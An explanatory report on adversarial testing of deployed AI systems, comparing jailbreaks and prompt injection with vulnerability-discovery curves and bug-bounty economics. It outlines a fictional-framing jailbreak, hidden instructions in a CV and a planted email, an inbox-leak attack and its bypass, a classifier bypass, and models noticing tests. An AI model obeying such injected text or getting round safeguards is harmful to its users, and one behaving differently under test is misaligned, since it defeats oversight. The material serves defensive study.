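# How long deployed AI systems need adversarial testing, and how to pay for it

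## What is tested after an AI system is released, and why is one test not enough?

Adversarial testing, or red teaming, means attacking a system, with permission, to find ways to make it fail. AI companies test their products this way before release. Attackers then keep trying for as long as anyone uses the product, so the companies keep testing too, with help from academics, government institutes and paid outsiders. In ordinary software, weaknesses sometimes become harder to find the longer people look. Whether this also happens in AI systems is still an open question, and how much testing they need after release depends on the answer.

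Attackers usually target a whole AI system rather than a model alone. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or text generation. A system combines one or more models with other parts, such as a chat window and content filters. Deployment means putting that system into operational use. An agent is a system that can use tools and act on its surroundings, for instance by creating files or doing things on the web, with little or no human oversight. The ChatGPT Atlas browser has a built-in agent that views pages, clicks and types as the user would, according to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025).

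AI red teams and computer security red teams have tended to test different parts of a released system. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), a position paper largely from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, draws on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about the older security red teams. Every AI paper described an attack on an AI component, and none of the security papers did. Real attackers target the weakest part of the system, which may be the model, a filter, a tool or the ordinary software around them.

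Here, "vulnerability" means a weakness in ordinary software that an attacker can exploit, and "flaw" means such a weakness in an AI model or agent.

One kind of flaw is vulnerability to a jailbreak, an input that makes a model give help it is meant to refuse. For example, an AI homework tutor might be meant to explain essays but never write them. A pupil could get an essay from it by asking for a scene in which a character reads a finished essay aloud. If the same fictional framing also produces lab reports, translations and maths answers with almost no rewording, it is a universal jailbreak, which works across a whole range of forbidden requests.

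In indirect prompt injection, an attacker with no access to the system hides instructions in material that an agent will read, and those instructions make the agent act against its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a harmless example in which a job applicant puts invisible text in a CV telling the recruiter's AI to approve the candidate for interview. In a demonstration by OpenAI, a user asked an agent for an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across a planted email while doing the job and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

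### From report to repair

In a typical software case, a researcher notices that odd punctuation in a shop's search box produces a database error, and suspects SQL injection, in which text typed by a visitor reaches the database and runs as a command. The researcher reports it through the shop's disclosure programme, a channel and set of rules for reporting weaknesses, with or without payment. A standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports is called a bug bounty. Staff then triage the report, checking whether it is valid, new and serious. If someone else independently finds the same flaw later, that is called a rediscovery.

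A programmer now replaces the lines of code that paste the visitor's text into the database command with a parameterised query, which sends the text separately. As David C explains, the database engine can then never interpret that text as an instruction. The shop installs the new version and the researcher tries the attack again. It fails, and so does every rewording of it. According to David C, attacks of this type peaked around 2010 and are now rare in websites because better defaults removed the cause.

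The repair of Claude Fable 5 went differently. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026 with safeguards that included classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests resembling dangerous hacking work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt the model that bypassed these safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of the researchers' findings and imposed export controls on 12 June. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

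Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in the report, because there was no faulty line of code to correct, and restored access on 1 July. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Fixing an SQL injection flaw with a parameterised query does not have this side effect.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the repair as a single filter tuned to block one technique. The 99% figure covers the prompts Amazon reported and doesn't show how well the filter works against prompts built on another idea. By Anthropic's assessment, the jailbreak was minor, and several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. But the sequence of steps would have been much the same for a serious jailbreak.

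The three common responses to a flaw are adding filters, retraining the model, and limiting what the agent may do. As an example of retraining, OpenAI built an AI attacker to search for prompt injections against its Atlas agent, trained a new version of the agent against the attacks this found, and shipped that version to all users. Limiting the agent leaves the model as it is and comes closest to a software patch, because ordinary code can enforce the limit however the attacker words the request. The limit still has to cover every route to the harm, and one well-documented case shows how hard that is.

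In 2025 the security company Radware found that a hidden instruction in an email could make ChatGPT's research agent leak data from the user's inbox through a web link. OpenAI received the report on 18 June and fixed the flaw in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025). Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) also states that OpenAI confirmed and fixed the flaw. OpenAI restricted ChatGPT to opening links exactly as given. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* reports that a Radware researcher then found a way to bypass this restriction completely. Radware announced the new attack, ZombieAgent, in January 2026.

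Some flaws remain when a company replaces one model with the next. FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards, reported in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that a public jailbreak written for DeepSeek's previous model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The same flaw can also appear in another company's models. Sinha and colleagues describe a flaw that let outsiders extract a model's training data. OpenAI fixed it after hearing about it, but Google later released models with the same flaw.

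### Why many flaws have no patch

Sinha and colleagues go further and argue that many of the best-known flaws in AI are unpatchable. They point mainly to adversarial examples, which are typically images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but an image classifier mislabels them. Researchers have worked on this problem for over a decade with little progress, whereas small code changes often fix software vulnerabilities. They attribute the difference to how the two kinds of system fail. A typical software vulnerability comes from an isolated mistake in source code that people can read, such as neglecting to check an input, while AI models fail in ways their makers do not predict and often cannot explain afterwards.

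"Unpatchable" here means that nobody knows a fix, which is a weaker claim than that none exists, and findings about image classifiers may not apply to chatbots. For language models, David C explains why a fix is hard to find. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. The recruiter's instruction and the applicant's CV reach it as one run of text, and nothing inside the model separates instructions to obey from data to read. Developers can train a model to favour instructions over data, mark the data as data, or scan for suspicious phrases. But these methods only add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks, and an attacker has endless ways to rephrase a message that a filter would catch. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection was. OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in saying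 otherwise, calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

Some flaws in conventional computer systems are also hard to eliminate. Sinha and colleagues name Spectre, a class of vulnerabilities in modern processors, and the Border Gateway Protocol, an insecure system for routing internet traffic that is too entrenched to replace. Engineers manage both by patching known exploits, making attacks harder and layering several defences. Such flaws are exceptional in software but seem close to normal in AI, and the advice is similar. Developers should assume the model can be fooled and design the rest of the system so that an attacker gains little by fooling it. David C relays a simple version of this advice for agents. When a model reads text from an outside party, its privileges should drop to what that party would have.

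### What changes after release

A test result applies only to the system as it was on the test date. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a 2026 handbook, points out that an agent can pass at deployment and fail after a model upgrade, since updates, added tools and new prompts all change what it does. The handbook recommends turning every discovered attack into an automated check that each new version must pass. These checks guard against old attacks coming back, but they cannot cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

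Filters also change, sometimes within weeks. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier, then rewrote the rules behind it to let more benign requests through. Such a change helps users, but results from attacks on the old classifier don't apply to the new one.

Even if the company changes nothing, users find new uses for a product. A user who connects an agent to an inbox, for example, lets anyone with an email address write to the agent. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares red teaming to acceptance testing, the checks a customer runs before taking delivery of software, and observes that no amount of testing before deployment can anticipate every problem when threats and user behaviour keep changing. Attackers also learn from one another. A jailbreak may take an expert weeks to devise, but once it is public, anyone can reuse it.

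Attackers also have AI. OpenAI's automated attacker steered the Atlas agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, using some strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red teaming or in outside reports. It could read the agent's private reasoning, an advantage criminals lack. But OpenAI expects such attackers to improve whenever the underlying models do, and outsiders can use better models too, so an agent that withstood last year's attackers may not withstand this year's.

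Some changes after release make a jailbreak less dangerous. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks gives the hypothetical example of one that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software vulnerability. That jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find Log4Shell, but it scores zero today because every scanner detects it.

Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before deployment even if the system never changes.

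### Finds per month and finds per hour

A discovery curve plots the cumulative number of weaknesses found, and its slope is the discovery rate. A flattening curve can suggest that finds are running out, but its meaning depends on whether the horizontal axis shows time or testing effort. The invented figures below cover two testing programmes over four months.

| Month | Programme A: hours of testing | Programme A: new flaws | Programme A: flaws per 100 hours | Programme B: hours of testing | Programme B: new flaws | Programme B: flaws per 100 hours |
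|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 20 | 5 | 100 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 200 | 10 | 5 | 200 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 100 | 5 | 5 | 400 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 60 | 3 | 5 | 800 | 8 | 1 |

The number of new flaws found each month depends on how much testing is done as well as how hard the system is to break. In Programme A, new flaws fall from 20 a month to 3, but an hour of testing finds as many in month four as in month one. The count fell because the testers lost interest or moved on, and the system is no harder to break than before. Programme B finds eight new flaws every month, but each takes eight times as much work by the end, so flaws are becoming scarcer or at least harder to reach. A company that tracked only the monthly counts would stop testing A's system rather than B's.

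Hours are an imperfect measure of effort. An expert can do more in an hour than a novice, and an automated attacker may make thousands of attempts in that time. Effort can also be measured in money. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks models by what it costs to jailbreak them reliably. The kind of flaw testers look for also matters. Before the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic, government bodies and outside firms attacked its safeguards for thousands of hours in total and found no universal jailbreak. The government had Amazon's narrow bypass within three days of release. The two results are compatible, because a long search for one kind of flaw reveals little about how common other kinds are.

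The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that succeed, which is different from how often people find new flaws. In FAR.AI's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the rate ranged from 98% to 100%, but a single jailbreak used repeatedly could produce that result. People who try often enough might still find a new flaw every day in a system that blocks 99 of every 100 attempts.

Testers need a rule for what counts as a new find. If each rewording of a prompt injection counts, they will never run out of finds, because a prompt can always be reworded. Sinha and colleagues suggest following computer security, which catalogues types of weakness in one list and individual vulnerabilities in another. Testers would then record an unpatchable flaw as a class, and each way of exploiting it as an entry under that class. They could run out of new classes while still adding entries, and a company in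 that position would need a different testing plan from one whose testers still find new classes every few months.

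## Do software vulnerabilities become harder to find as software ages?

Researchers have argued about this question since 2004, using public records of vulnerabilities in operating systems, browsers and web servers. They disagree partly because they counted different things and fitted different curves to the counts. Each curve is based on a different assumption about how many vulnerabilities are left.

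### Four shapes of discovery curve

In the table, t is the time since release, M is the number of vulnerabilities found so far, and N is the number present at release. The other letters are constants estimated from data. All rates are vulnerabilities found per unit of calendar time.

| Shape | Discovery rate | Total found by time t | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | λ | λt | There are so many vulnerabilities that removing some makes no difference |
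| Exponential decay (Goel-Okumoto) | bN e^(−bt) | N(1 − e^(−bt)) | The pool is finite, and searchers are equally likely to find any of the remaining vulnerabilities next |
| S-shaped logistic (Alhazmi-Malaiya) | aM(N − M) | N / (1 + c e^(−aNt)) | The pool is finite, but searchers need time to learn the software |
| Power law | C t^(−α) | C(t^(1−α) − 1) / (1 − α), counting from t = 1 | Some vulnerabilities are far easier to find than others |

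If vulnerabilities are found at a constant rate, a program with three discoveries a month in its first year still has three a month in its tenth. In that case, testing removes individual vulnerabilities without making the next one harder to find.

Under exponential decay, the discovery rate is proportional to the number of vulnerabilities still undiscovered. Suppose a program ships with 100 vulnerabilities and b, the constant of proportionality, is 0.1 per month. Searchers find about 10 in the first month, half within seven months and 91 within two years. Reliability engineers developed this model for ordinary software defects, and it is attractive because they can use it to decide when to stop searching. Once they have estimated N, the initial total, from the early finds, they can calculate how many remain and when few will be left.

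In the logistic model, discovery starts slowly because its rate depends on the number of vulnerabilities already found (M) as well as the number remaining (N − M). M is a proxy for how well searchers know the program and how much interest it attracts. The rate rises until half the vulnerabilities have been found, then falls. Finding few vulnerabilities in the first few months is therefore only weak evidence that the program has few, whereas under exponential decay it would suggest exactly that.

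Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, use the power law to predict how AI might change the search for vulnerabilities. The exponent α measures how quickly a searcher's rate of discovery falls. They take values from earlier experiments: about 0.4 for a crowd of people in a bug bounty programme, and 2 to 4 for simple fuzzers, which are programs that feed software huge numbers of slightly altered inputs and check for crashes. When the search has gone on ten times as long, the crowd still finds vulnerabilities at about 40% of its original rate, while a fuzzer's rate has dropped to 1% or less. By their estimates, a fuzzer initially finds about 85 vulnerabilities a week and the crowd about 6, but a fuzzer with an exponent of 2 is finding them more slowly than the crowd by the sixth week.

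The total number of vulnerabilities found levels off if the exponent is above 1 and grows forever if it is below 1. Lohn and Jackson concede that no real program contains infinitely many vulnerabilities, but they see no sign yet that human searchers are reaching the limit.

A power law can look like exponential decay for a while. If a program contains some vulnerabilities that last days and others that last decades, people find the easy ones first, and the discovery rate drops steeply. They then keep finding the hard ones at a slow rate for years. Someone who fitted an exponential to the steep part would wrongly conclude that few vulnerabilities remained.

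### The dispute over operating systems

*Is finding security holes a good idea?* (Rescorla, 2004) uses data from ICAT, a US government database of vulnerabilities. Rescorla counted the vulnerabilities found in four operating systems (Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and RedHat Linux 7.0) in each quarter after release. Neither a straight line nor an exponential curve showed a significant decline in any of the four, and the Windows NT counts were so irregular that the exponential fit failed altogether. Rescorla also grouped vulnerabilities by the year in which they entered the code. Of the groups for 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

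Failing to find a decline does not show that the rate is constant. The samples were small, with 39 vulnerabilities for FreeBSD and 51 for RedHat. In three of the four systems the fitted line sloped downwards, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out a flat one. Rescorla also pooled the whole data set, which was likely to exaggerate any decline because newer programs had not been around long enough for anyone to find old vulnerabilities in them. Even so, the exponential curve fitted to the pooled data implies a half-life of about 2.8 years.

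Rescorla then asked whether finding vulnerabilities pays. When a researcher reports one, the vendor publishes a fix, and criminals use the announcement to attack everyone who is slow to install it. Call the cost of those attacks C_pub. A researcher who keeps quiet causes no harm unless a criminal later finds the same vulnerability. In that case a period of secret attacks, costing C_priv, comes before the public ones. If p is the probability of rediscovery, reporting reduces the expected harm only when

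p (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If the pool of vulnerabilities is enormous, two searchers will rarely find the same one, so reporting does more harm than good. If the pool is slowly emptying, somebody will eventually find each vulnerability, but economists give future harm less weight than present harm. At a discount rate of 3% a year, reporting is worthwhile only if discovery by a criminal does at least 12% more harm than discovery by a researcher. At a rate of 12%, it has to do about 52% more. Rescorla thought even the lower figure unlikely, because secret attacks tend to be discovered quickly while users take months to install fixes. He recommended shifting some effort from finding vulnerabilities to patching and recovery.

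This argument depends on searchers drawing from the pool at random. Rescorla conceded that some vulnerabilities are obvious enough for several people to find, and p is high for those however large the pool is. The recommendation also covered only routine finds, and Rescorla left open the possibility that research into new classes of vulnerability is worthwhile.

Two years later, Ozment and Schechter challenged Rescorla's result in *Milk or Wine*, using better dates for when vulnerabilities entered the code. ICAT did not record those dates, and its entries often left out older versions, which made old vulnerabilities look new. Ozment and Schechter worked from the source code of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long put security first. They traced 140 vulnerabilities reported over 7.5 years to the versions that introduced them. Of these, 87 were already in the code when the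 study period began in May 1998. No new vulnerabilities could join that group, so it is a good test of whether a pool of vulnerabilities is depleted over time.

Searchers reported 58 of these old vulnerabilities in the first half of the period and 28 in the second. The 95% confidence intervals, 43 to 73 and 18 to 38, do not overlap. But the decline was slow, since the old vulnerabilities had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years, and longer if many remain undiscovered.

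The exponential model did not fit. Of the seven models that Ozment and Schechter tried, only Musa's logarithmic model passed their tests. They used it to estimate that the rate fell from one report every 20 days to one every 42, and that searchers had found 67.6% of the old vulnerabilities. This percentage deserves some caution. In the model's usual form, the rate behaves like a power law with an exponent of 1 and the number of vulnerabilities found never levels off, so the model implies no fixed total.

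The two papers conflict less than they appear to. The decline in OpenBSD became statistically significant only by the end of the sixth year. FreeBSD 4.0 and RedHat 7.0 had been out for about three years when Rescorla's data ended, so a similar decline could easily have gone unnoticed. That does not explain why no decline was detected in Windows NT and Solaris, which had been out for nearly seven years and had more than 100 vulnerabilities each. OpenBSD's developers may have been better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities.

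### What new code does to the count

Most users run software that keeps changing, so they care about the whole program as well as its oldest parts. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, began with a prediction from economic models of security that each further unit of investment yields less than the one before. If that held for vulnerabilities, developers should fix fewer of them over time. Neuhaus and Plattner counted the code changes that fixed vulnerabilities in Mozilla's programs, including the Firefox browser, and in two widely used server programs, Apache httpd and Apache Tomcat.

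Mozilla's rate of vulnerability fixes fell by 93%, from about 1.4 a day to under 0.1. Neuhaus and Plattner attributed the fall to Mozilla moving its code to another repository at the time, as changes of every kind were becoming rare in the old one. The rate for httpd stayed roughly level from 2007, and the rate for Tomcat rose. The researchers concluded that the supply of easily fixed vulnerabilities was not running out.

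Counting fixes is a crude way to measure how many vulnerabilities were found. One entry in Mozilla's records took 85 code changes because it covered 29 separate bugs, and nearly every Tomcat vulnerability took two because developers repaired two versions of the program. Neuhaus and Plattner could match only 21 of Tomcat's 89 vulnerabilities to a fix, and the unmatched ones came from reports of 2007 or earlier, which makes the early part of Tomcat's rise suspect. Their count also included vulnerabilities that came with new features, so the number of fixes could hold steady even as fewer old vulnerabilities remained.

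Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, collected 263 OpenBSD vulnerabilities from 1998 to 2020 and 1,630 Firefox vulnerabilities from 2011 to 2020, and divided the number in each release by its lines of code. This density generally fell from one release to the next in both programs. The density in newly written code, which they measured separately, fluctuated without improving. The programs became safer because developers fixed existing code, not because new code had fewer vulnerabilities per line.

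Some of that improvement may be an illusion, because people have had less time to search recent releases for vulnerabilities. Half of the OpenBSD vulnerabilities lasted more than 477 days before a patch appeared, and a tenth lasted more than 7.3 years. The equivalent figures for Firefox were 308 days and 4.2 years. A 2019 release would therefore have had unusually few known vulnerabilities in 2020, however many it actually contained. People had been able to inspect OpenBSD releases from the early 2000s for well over a decade, so the decline among those releases is less likely to be an illusion.

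### The quiet period after release

In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues measured how long after release the first few exploitable vulnerabilities became public in 700 releases of 38 popular software packages. In 431 of the releases (62%), the wait for the first vulnerability was longer than the gap between the first and the second. The median wait for the first was 110 days.

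In 62% of releases, the wait for the first vulnerability was longer than the wait between the first and the second. If vulnerabilities were found at a constant rate, this would happen by chance in about half of releases. Exponential decay predicts that it would happen in fewer than half, because the pool of undiscovered vulnerabilities is fullest on the day of release. The longer first wait is a tendency with many exceptions, but it held across operating systems, browsers and servers, and for both open and closed source code.

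Clark and colleagues attribute the quiet period before a release's first public vulnerability to attackers' need to learn how a program works before they can break it. In 77% of cases, the first public vulnerability also affected older versions of the program, so it had survived at least one earlier release and cannot have been especially easy to find. When the first vulnerability was in code new to the release, the quiet period was longer relative to the gap between the first and second vulnerabilities, as expected if attackers had more to learn. Clark and colleagues say their results support an S-shaped curve of vulnerability discovery in general, although the three phases of the Alhazmi-Malaiya model did not match their data.

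The paper also mentions other possible causes. The first find may supply a technique that works elsewhere in the program, or it may draw in more attackers. In the second case, finds speed up because more people are looking, even though the program is no easier to break.

### Nobody recorded the effort

All of these studies of released software measure finds or fixes per month, but nobody recorded how many people were searching, for how long or with what skill. Rescorla pointed out that the only available measure of effort was the number of vulnerabilities found, which was what the study was trying to explain. Ozment and Schechter wanted to divide by effort and skill but had no figures for either.

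Reports of old vulnerabilities in OpenBSD fell from 58 in the first half of the study period to 28 in the second, but the published data don't show whether people spent more or fewer hours searching. If they spent twice as many hours in the second half, finds per hour dropped by about three-quarters. If they spent half as many, finds per hour hardly changed, and vulnerabilities in the old code were no harder to find than before.

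Changes in effort can produce any of the four curves. The number of vulnerabilities found each month can fall because searchers leave, or hold steady because they work harder, as in the invented testing programmes A and B. A program that gains users slowly will seem to have few vulnerabilities at first. Neuhaus and Plattner counted the people who committed fixes. That number rose and fell with the number of fixes for Mozilla and Tomcat, but barely did so for httpd. These people repaired vulnerabilities, though, and may not have helped find them.

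Fuzzing experiments measure effort better because a computer can log every attempt. They show a steep decline in bugs found per unit of effort, but only for one simple method. Bug bounty records show pay, but they too usually leave out the hours worked.

### What AI tools found in old code in 2026

In early 2026, efforts to find vulnerabilities in old code increased sharply. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, its use of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed the 271 vulnerabilities found by an early version of a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview.

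Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox bugs in April, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. An AI model found 271 of them, of which 180 were high-severity, meaning an attacker might exploit them just by getting someone to visit a malicious web page. At least one of the bugs fixed in April was 20 years old, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

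The size of the jump in April depends on what one counts. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* points out that the official advisory for Firefox 150 lists just over 40 entries in CVE, the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and credits only three to Claude. SecurityWeek suggests that many of the 271 were minor, which is hard to reconcile with the high-severity ratings given to 180 of them. Part of the gap may exist because one CVE entry can cover several vulnerabilities, and Shi and colleagues found 175 entries that did in the older Firefox data. Counting only CVE entries would have missed most of the April jump.

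The rise went beyond Firefox. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the number of high- and critical-severity CVE entries at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The rise also began before Mythos Preview. Shostack + Associates' *Vulnerability Finding* cites a February Axios report that an earlier Anthropic model had found more than 500 serious vulnerabilities in open-source libraries. The firm called the typical targets of that period "semi-hard" because the announcements included nothing from the best-defended programs, such as Chrome.

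Higher spending could account for much of the increase. Anthropic's programme to secure important software with Mythos Preview offered partners up to $100 million in model use, and Epoch AI notes that earlier models might have found many of the same vulnerabilities with a similar budget. But spending alone could not have produced these results a year earlier. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* says that AI-written reports to open-source projects were mostly known as "unwanted slop" just a few months before.

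The result for curl, a code library for transferring data, was very different. Curl is one of the most heavily audited projects in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools.

### An empty pool or exhausted searchers?

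Firefox shows that software can contain many undiscovered vulnerabilities even when the discovery rate is low and steady. Shi and colleagues estimated how many vulnerabilities remained in each release by counting those found later, up to 2020. By that measure, the number remaining in Firefox was generally declining. The count missed any old vulnerability that went unnoticed until 2026, so the real number was higher than the estimate.

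Mozilla's account suggests why people had not found the others sooner. Fuzzers are productive, but they reach some parts of the code much better than others. Expert researchers find what fuzzers miss by reading the source code and reasoning about it, but there are few such experts. Mythos Preview reads code in a similar way, and Mozilla reports that an elite human researcher could have found every vulnerability the model found. On this account, the model supplied a great deal of cheap labour for an existing method. Fuzzing may have been finding fewer new vulnerabilities, but experts had never had enough time to exhaust what they could find by reading the code.

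A rough calculation with Lohn and Jackson's model supports this reading. With the human exponent of 0.4, the total number of vulnerabilities found grows as effort to the power of 0.6. If the starting total is the 1,630 Firefox vulnerabilities from 2011 to 2020, finding 271 more would take about 30% more effort than searchers had already spent. That is an enormous amount for a team of people to add in a few weeks, but plausible for a model running in many copies at once. The estimate ignores new code and everything found between 2020 and 2026, but it shows that much more of the same kind of search could explain the jump in April.

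Lohn and Jackson distinguish between AI that searches faster and AI that searches more inventively. In their example, the faster AI starts at ten times the human speed but slows down as people do. The more inventive AI starts at human speed, but its discovery rate declines with an exponent of only 0.04, so it hardly slows down. By their equations, the faster AI would find about 390 vulnerabilities in the first year and the more inventive one about 270. After ten years, the more inventive AI would have found about 2,500 and the faster one about 1,700. Lohn and Jackson conclude that faster search is better for cleaning up a program before release, while more inventive search could keep creating a lot of work for defenders. Mozilla's experience looks more like the result of faster search.

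After several AI scanners had examined curl's code, a stronger model found almost nothing, which suggests that even this kind of search eventually stops turning up vulnerabilities. But curl is a single, unusually well-maintained project, so the same may not hold for a browser. It may also contain vulnerabilities that no current tool can find. The 2026 evidence best fits the view that each method can find only some of the vulnerabilities in a program. As searchers find those, discoveries slow down, even though others remain. A better or cheaper method can then start a new run of discoveries. Running the same model over Firefox again, with the same budget, would show how many vulnerabilities the first search missed that the model is able to find.

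Cheap search also weakens Rescorla's case against looking for vulnerabilities, which relied on a low probability that someone else would find the same ones. That made sense when a few experts were each searching a different part of a large program. If attackers and defenders run similar models over the same code, they will tend to find the same vulnerabilities. According to Epoch AI, a security startup called AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a vulnerability is easier than finding it in a large codebase, but a defender who doesn't disclose one can no longer assume that others won't find it.

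Mozilla argues that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can now find them all. That may prove true of the old code in Firefox, if developers leave it alone. But every release adds new code, and Shi and colleagues found no sign that new code was getting cleaner. Mozilla's argument also depends on people being able to understand the program, and Mozilla itself warns that the code may become too complex for them to follow as AI takes on more of the development work. Bugs could then become more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve.

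## What happens to finds and pay after a bug bounty opens?

Bug bounty records contain details that most public vulnerability databases leave out, such as how many people reported vulnerabilities and what the company paid them. Researchers can use these records to count the hunters (outsiders who search in the hope of a reward) and estimate what each one stood to gain by continuing to search.

### A surge, then a long tail

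In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a platform that hosts bug bounties for other organisations, from the platform's start in December 2013 to February 2016. Most programmes had a burst of finds within weeks of opening, followed by a slow decline. To combine programmes of different sizes, the researchers put the weekly counts on a common scale and took the median at each programme age. This median fell roughly as t^(−0.4), where t is the time since the programme's launch. Lohn and Jackson used a power law with the same exponent for human crowds.

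Suppose a programme receives 10 valid reports in its first week. The table compares the power law with an exponential curve that gives the same number after one year.

| Time since launch | Finds per week, power law | Finds per week, exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 10 | 10 |
| 1 year | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 2 years | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 years | 1.2 | 0.02 |

After four years, the power law still predicts more than one find a week, while the exponential predicts less than one a year. Over years two through four, the company would have to pay for and fix about 230 vulnerabilities under the power law and about 65 under the exponential.

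The four-year figures are extrapolations, because no programme in the data was much more than two years old. The power law also understates the opening surge. In the example, the first ten weeks supply about a third of the first year's finds, but Maillart and colleagues report that the opening peak produced most of all finds. The bursts came at different times in different programmes, so taking a median may have flattened them.

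Some programmes did not follow the pattern. Twitter's finds came at an almost constant rate, and those of VKontakte, a Russian social network, peaked months after launch. Maillart and colleagues suggest marketing, media attention or differences between the programmes as possible reasons, but had no data to test them.

Penn State's *IST researchers aim to help companies fortify cyber defenses* describes an earlier study by Zhao, Grossklags and Liu as the first empirical study of two major platforms for reporting web vulnerabilities, HackerOne and China's Wooyun. According to a talk abstract from IMDEA Software (2016), the study also found that a considerable number of the HackerOne organisations received fewer reports over time, and that organisations that paid more tended to receive more reports.

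Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, studied a larger sample, more than 50,000 valid reports to HackerOne programmes between 2014 and 2020. Ng worked for HackerOne, which gave them access to private programmes as well as public ones. They estimated that, other things being equal, a programme at the 75th percentile of age received 2.56 fewer valid reports a month than one at the 25th percentile. This is a large drop, since the median programme received only four a month.

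Sridhar and Ng found the drop only when they compared each programme with its own earlier months. When they compared older programmes with younger ones, the difference was small and not statistically significant. One likely reason is that organisations that joined HackerOne in its early years differ from those that joined later. Sridhar and Ng may also have underestimated the drop, because programmes often add new products for hunters to attack over time, and they had no measure of this.

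### Why hunters move to newer programmes

Maillart and colleagues explain the decline through the hunter's expected payoff. Let k be the number of vulnerabilities that one hunter has found in one programme. The hunter's cumulative reward, R, grows as k^1.40, so later finds pay more than earlier ones. The chance of getting as far as k finds, P, falls as k^(−1.85). The expected payoff is the product of the two:

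P × R ∝ k^(−1.85) × k^1.40 = k^(−0.45).

Within one programme, a hunter with ten finds has earned about 25 times as much as a hunter with one, but is about 70 times rarer, so the expected payoff at ten finds is only about 35% of the payoff at one. For hunters who work across many programmes, the total reward for k finds grows a little more slowly, as k^1.24, but the chance of reaching k finds falls much more slowly, as k^(−1.05). Their expected payoff rises as k^0.19, and is about 55% higher at ten finds than at one. It therefore makes sense for hunters to take the easier finds in one programme and then try another.

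The model leaves out the cost of searching because the researchers had no data on it. It also treats a hunter who gives up the same as one who keeps searching and finds nothing. A hunter who reports two vulnerabilities and then leaves for a better-paid programme lowers the measured chance of a third find, however many vulnerabilities remain. The exponent of −1.85 therefore reflects both the difficulty of the search and hunters' decisions to stop.

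A programme can make up for these departures by recruiting. Total finds per programme grew slightly faster than the number of hunters, with an exponent of 1.10, so a programme with twice as many hunters had about 2.1 times as many finds. If all hunters were looking for the same few vulnerabilities, the second hundred hunters would add much less than the first hundred. Maillart and colleagues conclude that each hunter has a particular mix of skills, finds what those skills can reveal, and then struggles to find more. But their figures compare different programmes, and a company with a lot of software probably has more vulnerabilities and attracts more hunters, which would produce a similar pattern.

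It is also unclear how firm the limit on each hunter is. Few hunters find many vulnerabilities in one programme. In the data, hunters with ten times as many finds were about 43 times less common. The paper's text gives the maximum as about 40 finds per hunter in one programme, but the matching figure's caption gives it as about 400. A maximum of 40 would fit the idea that hunters soon run out of vulnerabilities they can find, while a maximum of 400 would mean that a few experts could keep finding them for a very long time.

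Maillart and colleagues also tested whether new programmes draw hunters away from existing ones. In their simplest regression, each launch on the platform was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme that month. The effect was smaller for older programmes, although the researchers had expected them to lose the most. In the regression that compares each programme with itself over time, the effect disappears when a programme is about 16 months old. Perhaps the hunters most inclined to leave had already gone by then.

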